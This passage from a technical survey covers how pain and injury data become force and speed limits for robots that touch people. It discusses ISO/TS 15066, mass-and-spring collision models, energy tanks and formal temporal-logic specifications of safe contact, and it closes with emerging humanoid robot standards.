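A graph suits plants with few state variables (up to about five in Majumdar and colleagues' examples) and tasks with several stages or irregular obstacles. The same graph can be used to check many properties of a plant, and if a proof fails, the unsafe path shows where to refine the graph. The certificates in these tests handled up to nine variables and cover unlimited time, but each one proves a single property. More complex tasks need more complex functions. A closure certificate, for example, takes pairs of states as input so that it can show whether the plant can keep returning to a region forever.

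Certificates are convenient when engineers retrain a controller. The old certificate function may still satisfy its conditions in the new loop, and engineers can check this once without training a new one. With a graph, the program has to recompute the edges of every cell where the commands have changed.

Both methods need a model. A tool can't draw the edges from a cell without a bound on where the cell's states go, and Abate notes that the solver in the learner's loop uses full knowledge of the model. Replacing the solver with samples, as in the electric-motor example in the first section, gives a statistical guarantee instead. A model with bounded uncertainty is enough, though. For example, |x| − 1.5 is a valid certificate for every motor with b between 0.5 and 1.9, but not for the unsafe motor in that example, which has b = 2.1.

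## From pain and injury data to a limit on robot speed

Every method in the previous sections takes the set E of unsafe states as given. When a robot may touch someone, engineers derive E from experiments in which volunteers report when contact starts to hurt. The usual result is a limit on the robot's speed for each part of the body it might touch, which a proof tool can check like any other condition on the state.

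### Pressing until it hurts

The basic instrument is an algometer, which presses a small metal block against the body with slowly increasing force. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an operator turns a crank to increase the force by about 5 newtons per second, and the volunteer flips a switch at the first slight pain. The force at that moment is the person's pain threshold at that spot.

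*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Mainz measured such thresholds in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) drew on them for the force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The Mainz tests covered only quasi-static contact, meaning sustained pressing or clamping. Tissue tolerates more force for a short time, so the specification doubles the limits for transient contact, an impact of less than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face. The hand's limit, for example, rises from 140 to 280 N.

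In 2025, ISO copied these limits and the method for applying them, without changes, into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for industrial robot applications. Under the revised standard, "collaborative" now describes a complete application, with its tool, task and surroundings, rather than a robot by itself.

The limits in the standard are less well supported than their inclusion there suggests. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, write that the limits came from a literature survey and had not been verified in experiments with people. This is hard to reconcile with the Mainz measurements, unless the force limits came from the survey and the pressure limits from Mainz.

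Pain thresholds also vary widely between people, so a limit has to be set at some percentile. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) uses the 75th, following ISO/TS 15066 and related studies. At that force, three quarters of the volunteers have already reported pain. The study's values for pain onset were still lower than the ISO limits, so many people would probably feel pain from a robot that complies with those limits. Its values for maximum bearable pain were higher than the limits, and very few volunteers who reached that level of pain had even minor bruises.

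The limits are therefore better understood as protection against injury than against pain. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), who tested 90 Korean men for *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, state the underlying assumption that pain starts before mild injury does. Lucas and colleagues cite an estimate that injury takes about three times the force that causes slight pain, but add that nobody has fully explained the relationship. Their 11 volunteers were all men, and they note that older people have lower pain thresholds and that younger women tend to have lower ones than men of the same age.

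### Two masses and a spring

A force limit is awkward for a controller to enforce because the force appears only once the collision has begun, whereas speed can be limited beforehand. ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit using a model in which the robot, with mass m_R, moves at speed v towards a body part at rest, with mass m_H. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the tissue. Both masses are effective masses, which measure how strongly the robot and the body part resist acceleration at the contact point along the contact direction.

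The spring is shortest when both masses move at the same speed v*. Since momentum is conserved, v* = m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy that is missing at this moment is in the spring:

½·m_R·v² − ½·(m_R + m_H)·v*² = ½·μ·v²,  where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H).

A spring that pushes with force F holds the energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal at F = F_max gives the speed limit

v_max = F_max/√(μk) = (F_max/√k)·√(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

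With U = F_max²/2k for the energy limit, the same speed is √(2U/μ). (Zanella and colleagues' version of the formula ends with an expression that has U where √(2U) belongs, so its units are wrong.)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a quasi-static limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 0.6 kg for hands and fingers. For a robot with m_R = 5 kg, μ is 0.536 kg, and the transient limit of 280 N allows the robot to hit the hand at up to 1.40 m/s. In the model, the force peaks after 4 ms, when the tissue is compressed by 3.7 mm. The robot has 4.9 J of kinetic energy at that speed, but only 0.52 J goes into the tissue because the hand is pushed away.

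A hand lying against a table can't recoil when the robot hits it. Zanella and colleagues represent this clamping by making the hand's effective mass m_H infinite, so that the reduced mass μ equals the robot's effective mass m_R and all the robot's kinetic energy goes into the tissue. With the quasi-static limit, this gives a maximum speed of 0.23 m/s.

| Force limit | Hand can recoil | Hand is clamped |
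|---|---|---|
| 280 N (transient) | 1.40 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 140 N (quasi-static) | 0.70 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for quasi-static contact but still uses the body part's finite mass. For a clamped hand, this gives a speed limit of 0.70 m/s, three times the speed that keeps the force below 140 N.

Many derivations, including the one in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), assume a fully inelastic collision, in which the bodies don't spring apart. Zanella and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't need this assumption. The force peaks at maximum compression, so what the tissue does afterwards doesn't affect the peak.

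A more serious omission is the robot's motors. If they keep pushing with a constant force P during the impact, the peak force on a clamped hand is

F = P + √(P² + m_R·k·v²).

At 0.23 m/s, a push of 50 N raises the peak force from 140 to 199 N. Once the robot has come to rest against the hand, the remaining force depends entirely on the motors, so a speed limit can't replace a limit on sustained force.

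### Newer measurements of the body

Behrens and Zimmermann used data from over 100 people whom Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, had tested with a swinging pendulum and an algometer. Their report lists force limits for short impacts and the stiffness of the tissue at each place on the body. The speeds in the table come from the formula above, with m_R = 5 kg and the ISO values for the mass of each body part.

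| Place | Transient limit: ISO | Measured | Stiffness: ISO | Measured | Speed: ISO | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 233 N/mm | 0.22 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Shoulder joint | 420 N | 110 N | 35 N/mm | 18 N/mm | 1.06 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Breastbone | 280 N | 110 N | 25 N/mm | 26 N/mm | 0.84 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Abdominal muscle | 220 N | 80 N | 10 N/mm | 1.7 N/mm | 1.04 m/s | 0.92 m/s |
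| Forearm muscle | 320 N | 170 N | 40 N/mm | 21 N/mm | 1.34 m/s | 0.98 m/s |
| Back of the hand | 280 N | 250 N | 75 N/mm | 48 N/mm | 1.40 m/s | 1.56 m/s |

The doubled limit is close to the measured one for the hand but looks much too high for the trunk. At the shoulder, breastbone and abdomen, the measured limit for a short impact is lower than even the ISO limit for sustained pressing. The abdomen's speed limit hardly changes, but only because the tissue is also far softer than ISO assumes.

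The measured stiffness values describe only the steep, straight part of the force curve. They come from impacts with one hard block, 14 mm square, and Behrens and Zimmermann rescaled them to represent blunter contact. Slow pressing gave lower values, because soft tissue resists more when something deforms it faster. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), an impact trial with 37 volunteers, found that results differ considerably between studies and attributes this to the different contact conditions.

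**Contact area.** A sharp edge hurts more than a flat surface at the same force, so the standard also limits pressure. For a pressure limit p and contact area A, the maximum force is F_max = A·p. Zanella and colleagues conclude that doubling the area doubles the permitted speed. This can hold only while pressure is the stricter limit, because the separate force limit doesn't grow with the area.

Even that rule is doubtful given the data from Lucas and colleagues, who pressed square blocks of three sizes against six places on the arm and hand. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 N with the 7 mm block, 64 N with the 14 mm block and 32 N with the 24 mm block. The corresponding pressures are about 40, 32 and 6 N/cm². Someone who measured with the smallest block and assumed a constant pressure limit would have predicted 231 N for the largest, seven times the measured value.

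The medium block needed the greatest force at all six places. An anaesthetic cream on the skin raised the threshold for the small and large blocks but made no clear difference for the medium one. Lucas and colleagues suspect that the pain shifts from the skin to deeper tissue, but say the mechanism needs further study. The exact values are uncertain because the study had 11 volunteers and used a hand-turned crank.

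The speed limit depends on the effective mass of the body part that the robot hits. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO/TS 15066 gives it an effective mass of 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but the standard gives it 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person's leg can't recoil. The standard gives the hand 0.6 kg on the assumption that it moves fairly freely. If someone braces an arm so that the hand responds like a 2 kg mass, the speed limit falls from 1.40 to 0.86 m/s. The robot can't easily detect this before contact.

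### How heavy the robot feels

For the robot's mass, ISO/TS 15066 uses a simple rule: half the mass M of all moving parts plus the load m_L, or m_R = M/2 + m_L. The actual effective mass depends on the arm's posture q and on the direction u of the contact:

m_u(q) = 1/(uᵀ·J(q)·M(q)⁻¹·J(q)ᵀ·u).

In this formula, M(q) is the matrix of the arm's inertia, and J(q) converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point.

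For a uniform rod of mass m and length L that swings about one end, the formula reduces to (mL²/3)/r² at a distance r from the pivot. A 6 kg rod therefore has an effective mass of 2 kg at its tip and 8 kg halfway along, while the ISO rule gives 3 kg everywhere. The calculated speed limit is lower than necessary where the rule's value is too high, and unsafe where it is too low.

Zanella and colleagues compared the ISO and posture-dependent mass estimates for a Franka Emika Panda, a common seven-joint arm, over a grid of positions and 20 contact directions. The ISO estimate was 5.5 kg. Depending on the body part, it gave speed limits that were 56% to 90% of the average limit from the posture-dependent estimate. In pendulum tests on this arm and another, the posture-dependent estimate was within 8% of the measured mass.

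An arm with more joints than its task requires can do the task in a posture that has a low effective mass in the likely direction of impact. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi instead propose a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. But the force on the hand in the example peaks after 4 milliseconds, so a controller that runs a thousand times a second can update only about four times before the peak.

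### Tests against real collisions

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested the formula with four commercial robots and a device that measures collision forces. Because the device represented a hand that can't move away, they set m_H to infinity. They chose speeds between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s, for which the formula predicts a force slightly below the transient limit of 280 N. The measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 N, and five of the eight exceeded the limit. The force also depended on where in its workspace the robot struck the device.

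A better estimate of the robot's mass made the result worse. For the Franka arm, the ISO rule gives 5.5 kg and the posture-dependent formula gives 2.9 kg. The lower mass allows a higher speed, 0.55 m/s, at which the measured forces were 347 and 413 N. An accurate mass helps little when the speed formula leaves out other causes of force. Kirschner and colleagues mention how sensitively a robot detects contact and how far it travels before it stops, which both determine how long the motors keep pushing.

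The earlier mistake of treating a clamped hand as free would have allowed a speed of about 1.25 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues expected forces above 500 N at that speed, more than their device could take, so they didn't test it. This mistake is easy to make because ISO/TS 15066 uses "transient" both for short contact and for contact in which the body part can recoil.

Their conclusion that the model overestimates the force on the back is questionable, because they compare the measurements with the limit of 420 N rather than with the model's prediction. At the speeds they list for an immovable back, the formula predicts only about 175 N, and seven of the eight measurements were higher.

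Kirschner and colleagues advise against using the formula for clamped impacts and recommend measured maps of force against speed for each robot. Finding a safe speed by experiment took them about 52 minutes for one contact point and one body part. At that rate, three points and two body parts take more than five hours, and the measurements must be repeated whenever the workcell changes. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (2025) also uses measurements to set permitted speeds, because the force depends on the mounted tool and the robot's pose.

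### What uncertainty costs

A proof has to hold for the worst values the evidence allows. The permitted speed falls as F_max decreases or as k, m_R or m_H increases, so the worst case combines the lowest F_max with the highest k, m_R and m_H. Suppose that for a free hand F_max lies between 250 and 280 N, k between 48 and 89 N/mm, m_R between 4 and 6 kg, and m_H between 0.6 and 2 kg. The permitted speed is then 0.68 m/s, about half the 1.40 m/s of the original calculation.

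Not knowing which body part the robot will hit lowers the speed limit far more. For the Panda, Zanella and colleagues calculate an average limit of 1.69 m/s for a forearm that can recoil. If the forearm may be clamped and the controller uses the ISO mass, the limit falls to 0.34 m/s. If the robot might also hit the face, the limit is 0.10 m/s, and the arm takes ten seconds to move one metre. Cameras that reliably recognise body parts and possible clamping could recover much of the lost speed, but the proof would then depend on the cameras too.

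### Energy, power and injury

Force and pressure limits require a long chain of assumptions about tissue and contact. Several other measures shorten the chain by predicting injury directly.

**Absorbed energy.** Researchers have loaded skulls and neck vertebrae until the bones broke and calculated how much energy they absorbed before breaking. In the skull tests, this energy varied less with loading speed than peak force did. Most of these data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, so they are useful for studying fractures but of little use for bruises. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) adds 1,080 experiments in which pig tissue represented human hands and fingers. Impacts at an angle, which let the object slide along the skin, required more energy to cause injury than perpendicular ones. The results still need validation with human subjects.

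Energy is a poor predictor of pain. The 0.13 joules that produce 140 N in the hand's model would produce only 51 N in tissue with the abdomen's ISO stiffness of 10 N/mm. Contact area matters too, since a needle can deliver a given energy to a tiny spot, while a foam ball can spread it harmlessly. *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) also lists the rate of deformation and the density of receptors in the skin among the influences on pain. A safe energy limit for pain therefore has to be derived from force and pressure limits, so it still depends on the same chain of assumptions.

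Some papers require the robot's whole kinetic energy to stay below U, although a body part that is free to move absorbs only part of it. For the hand and the transient limit, this lowers the maximum speed from 1.40 m/s to 0.46 m/s, the value for a clamped hand. The stricter rule is correct where clamping is possible, but elsewhere it slows the robot unnecessarily.

**Power.** The same energy can do more damage if it arrives faster. Head Impact Power, for example, relates the power of an impact to the probability of concussion. But a robot that holds a hand motionless against a table delivers no power, however hard it presses, because power is force times speed. For such contact, Zanella and colleagues suggest also considering the strain, the duration and whether the tissue has time to recover.

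**Head-injury criteria.** The car industry's Head Injury Criterion uses the head's acceleration a, in multiples of gravity:

HIC = max (t₂ − t₁)·[(1/(t₂ − t₁))·∫ a dt]^2.5,

where the integral runs from t₁ to t₂ and the maximum is over all short time windows. A value of 650 corresponds to a 5% risk of serious injury. In tests with robots that weighed between 15 and 2,350 kg, the criterion stayed in its lowest risk band at impact speeds of up to 2 m/s.

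A low HIC does not show that a contact is safe. In the mass-and-spring model, a very heavy robot that hits a forehead at 2 m/s produces an HIC of about 60, but the force is about 1,600 N, more than twelve times the ISO limit. A head trapped against a wall hardly accelerates, so its HIC stays near zero even while the robot crushes it.

**Injury maps.** Hoffmann (2024), in lecture slides on humanoid robots, presents a method from *On making robots understand safety*, a 2012 paper by Haddadin and colleagues. An injury map records which injuries result from each combination of mass and speed for an object of a given shape. The controller calculates the robot's effective mass and looks up the highest speed that causes no injury at that mass. The map needs no estimate of tissue stiffness or force, and a verification tool can bound both of its inputs. However, each new tool shape and body part needs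 its own experiments, and a map made from free impacts doesn't cover clamping.

### Why a passive robot can still hurt someone

Engineers often design robots for physical contact to be passive. A system is passive if the energy it gives out never exceeds the energy it has stored plus the energy it has received. With an initial store S(0), this means that

∫ F·v dt ≤ S(0)

for the force F that it exerts on its surroundings and the velocity v of the contact point. Two passive systems remain passive when connected, so a passive robot can touch an unknown object without setting off growing oscillations. That is valuable, since nobody has a complete model of everything the robot may touch.

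But S(0) can be any finite number, so a passive robot can still exert a large force on a person. Suppose a passive robot's controller makes the arm behave like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, and the target is 0.3 m away. The virtual spring holds 45 joules. If that energy all goes into moving our 5 kg arm, the arm reaches 4.2 m/s and hits a free hand in its path with about 850 N, three times the transient limit. If the hand is instead clamped between the resting arm and a table, the spring presses on it with almost 300 N for as long as the target stays there.

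An energy tank turns passivity into an adjustable limit on how much energy the controller can add to the robot. The tank is a number in the control program that records how much energy is left. The program subtracts from it whenever the controller adds energy to the robot, and the controller must stop adding energy when the number reaches zero. This works for any controller, including a neural network. Zanella and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning agent that learned its task within such a limit.

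The initial amount of energy in the tank is hard to choose. A clamped hand tolerates 0.13 joules under the quasi-static limit, but accelerating an effective mass of 5 kg to 0.5 m/s takes 0.63 joules. The robot may stop halfway through its task if the tank is small, but a very large tank never runs empty and so has no influence on what the robot does, even though the proof of passivity is still valid.

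Some designs also limit the power that leaves the tank. One recent version guarantees a chosen power limit and keeps the energy finite, but the designer can't also set a strict upper limit on the energy, which makes compliance with ISO/TS 15066 hard to verify. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) recommend compliant, energy-aware control as the robot's normal behaviour, with explicit limits on contact force or injury where necessary. They note that guarantees for such limits still depend on the models of contact and injury.

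## What a formal definition of safe contact has to settle

"No contact" is easy to write down. If M(t) is the space that the robot occupies at time t and H(t) the space that the person occupies, it means

M(t) ∩ H(t) = ∅.

Checking that a robot avoids contact with people takes geometry and a bound on how fast people move. Whether contact is harmless also depends on whose body the robot touches, why it touches them, and what has happened to that body before. The same push on a forearm can be therapy for one patient and injure another, and it hurts more on a fresh bruise.

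### Two candidate formulas

The force limits from the previous section can be written in temporal logic, a language for statements about how things change over time. Let F be the contact force, and let c be true while the robot and the person touch. Then the requirement is

□( F ≤ F_tra ∧ (⊟₀.₅ c → F ≤ F_qs) ).

The box □ means "at every moment", and ⊟₀.₅ c means that c has been true throughout the last 0.5 seconds. The formula therefore requires that the force never exceed the transient limit F_tra, and that it stay within the quasi-static limit F_qs once a contact has lasted half a second. For the hand, F_tra is 280 N and F_qs is 140 N. Because the formula involves a duration, a reachset-conformant model must include contact time as an output.

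Liu and Althoff, in *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, start from the goal that a robot should not actively cause harm. They require that, at every moment,

standstill ∨ no contact ∨ safe force,

where ∨ means "or". Standstill means that every joint speed is zero. Safe force means that the highest force a predicted collision could produce is within F_tra, and that the force it finally settles at is within F_qs. They set no time for the settling. If the force on a hand takes two seconds to fall from 250 to 130 N, it satisfies their condition but violates the formula above.

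Neither definition gives the right answer in every case.

| Situation | Force formula | Three-part condition |
|---|---|---|
| A tool presses on a hand with 100 N over 0.2 cm² | safe | safe |
| A stopped arm holds a hand against a table with 300 N | unsafe | safe |
| Someone swings a hand into a stationary arm | unsafe | safe |
| A humanoid locks its joints and topples onto someone | unsafe | safe |
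| A robot stands in a corner, switched off | safe | safe |

The tool exerts 500 N/cm², more than ten times the pressure at which the smallest block in Lucas and colleagues' tests began to cause pain just above the elbow. Liu and Althoff exclude this case by assuming blunt contact, and they say that sharp edges need pressure limits. Adding such a limit is simple in principle, but the model then has to include the shape of the tool and of whatever it touches.

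The stopped arm satisfies the three-part condition however hard it presses, since its joints don't move. Liu and Althoff's control algorithm is stricter than their condition because, when a collision is possible, it also checks the force on a clamped hand at the end of the braking manoeuvre. Accepting a standstill only if the force is within F_qs would repair the condition, but it would also make the robot responsible for the swung hand.

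Suppose that hand moves at 2 m/s, the highest speed Liu and Althoff allow for. In the mass-and-spring model from the previous section, it hits an immovable arm with about 420 N, one and a half times the transient limit. The arm didn't cause the collision, but no controller can prevent the violation unless the arm can move away in time. Zanella and colleagues use a similar case, in which a person runs into a stationary robot, to show that defining safety can become a philosophical problem.

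Standstill is a permanently safe state for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid with locked joints falls over. If we treat it as a uniform rod 1.7 metres tall, its top is moving at about 3.8 m/s when it reaches the head of a seated person, 1.2 metres above the floor. For comparison, the speed limit near a forehead was 0.22 m/s for a 5 kg arm. A robot lifting a patient has the same problem, because it may drop the patient if its motors stop.

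A switched-off robot meets every limit but is useless, so a specification must also include a goal, such as the goal sets described in the first section.

The force formula has another gap, because its clock restarts whenever contact breaks. An arm could repeatedly strike a hand with 270 N for 0.4 seconds and let go for 0.1 seconds without ever violating the formula, although the average force would be 216 N. Requiring a longer pause before the clock restarts would rule this out, but someone would have to decide how long tissue needs to recover.

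### Pain, injury or discomfort

People who work on robot safety disagree on what counts as harm. Pagliarani and colleagues follow the terminology of machinery safety, in which harm means physical injury or damage to health, so brief pain without injury would not count. *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* (Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues, 2018) treats any source of potential harm or discomfort as a hazard.

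Researchers can measure a pain limit on living volunteers, and it usually leaves a margin before injury. But Zanella and colleagues note that injury thresholds vary less between people, because they are based on objective criteria such as broken bones rather than on volunteers' reports. A pain limit can also forbid useful contact, such as a therapist's robot stretching a stiff joint.

Safety is also an argument for including discomfort. Pagliarani and colleagues mention that a fast, close approach can startle people, and a startled person may stumble or jerk an arm into the robot. But discomfort depends on what the person expects. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that people have to perceive a robot as safe before they trust it, which may take a considerable extra margin. The size of that margin can't be determined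 from force or distance measurements alone.

For accidental contact, pain seems the most practical choice, since it is the only one of the three with limits for many parts of the body.

### A hard limit or a tolerated probability

Pagliarani and colleagues measure how far a contact is from its limit by the margin

ρ(t) = 1 − F(t)/F_max.

With a limit of 140 N, a force of 105 N gives a margin of 0.25 and a force of 154 N gives −0.1. Before each action a, the robot predicts a lower bound L_α(a) on the smallest margin that will occur. The actual smallest margin should fall below this bound in at most a fraction α of trials. The robot carries out the action only if L_α(a) is positive, and otherwise switches to a fallback.

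If α is 0.01 and the bound is always barely positive, a robot that makes 500 movements a day could exceed the force limit five times a day. α restricts only how often the robot exceeds the limit, so a force of 141 N counts the same as one of 1,400 N. Confirming an α of one in a million would take about three million trials without a violation, by the formula for clean trials in the first section.

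A hard limit avoids these problems, but because pain thresholds vary between people, even a perfect proof that the force stays below 140 N leaves some unstated chance of pain. Zanella and colleagues describe ISO's view of safety as keeping risk at an acceptable level, which implies that it won't be zero. The advantage of specifying α is that part of this risk becomes explicit, so others can dispute the number.

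### Children, frail people and habit

The ISO limits come from tests on healthy adult volunteers. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the standard for industrial robots, doesn't apply where the public, people of all ages or non-working adults have access. A robot in a home or hospital needs limits that depend on the person p as well as the body part b, so F_max becomes F_max(b, p).

Applying the lowest limit to everyone is sound, but it may leave a robot too weak to do anything useful for an adult. For some people, no limit is available. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a premature infant, for whom contact near the head or airway would need separate evidence. If the robot instead adjusts its limits to the person it recognises, mistaking a frail patient for a nurse becomes a safety failure.

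Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that there is no model of a "typical" human. Abilities differ between people, and they change within a day through fatigue and over months through recovery or decline. People also become less careful with a machine as they get used to it, so the number of collisions can rise even though the robot hasn't changed. An α measured with cautious newcomers would then be too optimistic.

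### Contact that people want

Robots that only avoid contact may stop or back away so often that nobody can work with them, as Pagliarani and colleagues warn. In care and rehabilitation, contact is often the purpose of the robot, and too little force can be as dangerous as too much. Holding up a person who weighs 70 kg takes about 690 N, more than any of the limits in the previous section. A hoist does this harmlessly by spreading the load over a large sling. A specification for such a robot needs a lower limit as well,

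F_min ≤ F ≤ F_max,

and F_min depends on how much of their own weight the person can carry at that moment.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a harder version of this problem. A rehabilitation robot should keep the patient upright but otherwise not interfere, because the patient benefits from doing the work. The positions and speeds of the robot and patient are not enough to define "too much help", since the same support can be necessary for one patient and excessive for another. Researchers have written formal specifications for simpler kinds of wanted contact, such as handing over an object, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues found very few examples.

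Permission matters too. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots* reports on a plan by China's industry ministry under which users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact explicitly and in advance. As a formula, this is simply

□( intimate contact → confirmed ).

The difficult parts are defining "intimate" and deciding what the robot should do if someone withdraws permission halfway through a lift, since letting go at once would satisfy the formula but drop the person.

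### Who caused the contact

The word "actively" in Liu and Althoff's goal exempts a robot that isn't moving. Without an exception like this, every robot within reach of a swinging hand would be unsafe. But an arm can also move into a runner's path and stop a twentieth of a second before the runner hits it. The three-part condition still holds, because the arm is stationary at the moment of collision.

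One could count the arm as stationary only after it has stood still long enough for people to notice and avoid it. Someone moving at 2 m/s who needs half a second to react travels a metre before reacting, so this waiting time would have to depend on how fast nearby people move.

Another option is assume-guarantee reasoning, which Kress-Gazit and colleagues discuss. The specification takes the form A → G, where A describes how the person behaves and G is what the robot guarantees if A holds. Liu and Althoff's analysis fits this pattern. They assume that the hand moves at no more than 2 m/s, that the person doesn't push against the robot, and that the hand stays passive after the impact. A startled person could easily break the last assumption.

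The assumptions in A can be too strong. If one of them is that people keep their hands out of the workspace, almost any robot satisfies the specification. Vicentini and colleagues therefore include human errors in their model, whether they come from tiredness, absent-mindedness or any other cause. This seems right, because a proof that excludes foreseeable mistakes leaves out many of the situations in which people get hurt.

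### Conditions that only perception can decide

The limits depend on terms such as "the head" and "clamped", but a controller has only its sensors' estimate of them. Suppose the sensors deliver a set B of all the body parts that the robot might touch next. A cautious specification then requires

F ≤ the smallest F_max(b) for any b in B.

If someone wipes their forehead, B contains both the hand and the forehead, and the transient limit falls from 280 to 130 N. This is sound as long as B always contains the body part the robot touches, which is an assumption about the sensors.

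Detecting that a body part is clamped is harder than detecting that it is the head, because clamping depends on what would happen if the robot pushed. Zanella and colleagues report that most industrial sites assume the worst case instead of using perception to adapt their limits, partly because the technology isn't reliable enough and partly because smaller companies prefer cheaper solutions. Reflections and dust in factories can also disrupt a humanoid's perception, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

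### Four ways to write the specification

Fixed thresholds are the easiest to check because an inspector can test them with a force gauge, every manufacturer has to meet the same number, and the robot doesn't need to recognise anyone. But a simple threshold can miss what makes contact dangerous, such as the mass behind it. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily, 2026) describes China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. In the mass-and-spring model, a 5 kg arm at that speed hits a clamped hand with about 306 N, while an 80 kg robot with its whole mass behind the contact would produce more than 1,200 N. The standards also expect a robot to be able to walk at 1 m/s or faster on flat ground, so it has to detect people reliably to slow down for them.

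A risk assessment looks at each application separately. Vicentini and colleagues automate part of this work with a method called SAFER-HRC. They describe the operators, the robot, the layout and the known types of hazard in a temporal logic with discrete time steps. For example, the formula

Alw(leave_home → Dist(at_target, 3))

means that whenever the robot leaves its home position, it is at its target three time units later. A program then explores every order of actions that the model allows, including human errors, and gives each hazard a risk score based on its severity and likelihood. If a score is too high, a human assessor chooses a protective measure, such as a lower speed or a different path, and runs the program again.

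The best argument for this approach is that danger depends on the whole arrangement. A sharp tool is dangerous only if someone can get near it while it moves, and an expert who checks the possibilities by hand may miss a rare sequence of actions that leads to this. However, the program can find only the types of hazard that someone has described, and the likelihoods also need evidence. Vicentini and colleagues themselves criticise probabilistic models of human behaviour whose developers had to invent the data because no real data were available.

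Kress-Gazit and colleagues favour formal models of the interaction with explicit assumptions. They consider it unrealistic to verify a complete system of robot and human, so every guarantee rests on assumptions, stated or not. Stating them shows engineers when the guarantee holds. It also lets a monitor switch the robot to a safe mode when an assumption fails, if the robot has one and can reach it in time.

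Pagliarani and colleagues want limits that depend on the person and the task. Their example is a humanoid with soft arms that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. The designers set separate limits and a separate α for patients, visitors and staff, and the robot uses the conservative limits when it can't identify the person in front of it. The example also covers pinched fingers, spilled water and falls. Every safety claim has to name the intended users, the task, the surroundings and the permitted kinds of contact. Only this approach can treat a nurse and an infant differently and still allow the contact each needs. It also needs the most data, and the hospital example has been worked out only on paper.

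These approaches can be combined, because an adapted limit is still a threshold, and a risk assessment can determine which differences between people matter for a given task. But measured limits currently exist mainly for healthy adults, so a specification with separate limits for everyone else would have to rely heavily on guesses.

### Standards for humanoid robots

Some humanoid robots now weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Manufacturers say they know of no serious injuries, but one humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China.

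Existing safety standards leave a gap for industrial mobile robots that balance themselves. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO says that the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the ones for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover factories. The new standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is now a committee draft. It applies to robots that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power, regardless of how many legs or arms they have. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the trade association A3 says the industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

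The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO 13482 is the relevant document for robots in homes. Its new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft awaiting approval and addresses the conditions for physical contact between robots and people.

Xinhua reports that China has a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the industry ministry also opened a consultation on plans for mandatory standards on mechanical and electrical safety, alongside the one on ethics. These are still plans, so engineers can't yet take any limits from them. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most deal with physical safety and fewer with standards.

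A formal specification for a humanoid needs a safe state other than standstill. Mint describes an 80 kg model by the German company Neura Robotics that first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Its safe state could be lying on the floor, provided nobody is in the space it sweeps as it collapses. This is the "no contact" condition again, with M as that space, which is much smaller for a robot that folds up than for one that topples. If the robot is holding a person, it has to put them down first, so no immediate stop is safe. Other manufacturers avoid the problem by replacing the legs with a heavy wheeled base, which makes standstill safe again as long as the robot isn't holding or clamping anyone.

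## Proving force limits when a robot touches a person

Liu and Althoff combined a conformant model, reachable sets and force limits in one experiment with a robot arm and a human hand. They describe it as the first use of formal methods to verify controllers for physical contact between people and robots. Before each short motion, their program computes the largest force a collision could produce, and the robot continues only if that force is within the limits.

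### Equations for a free and a clamped hand

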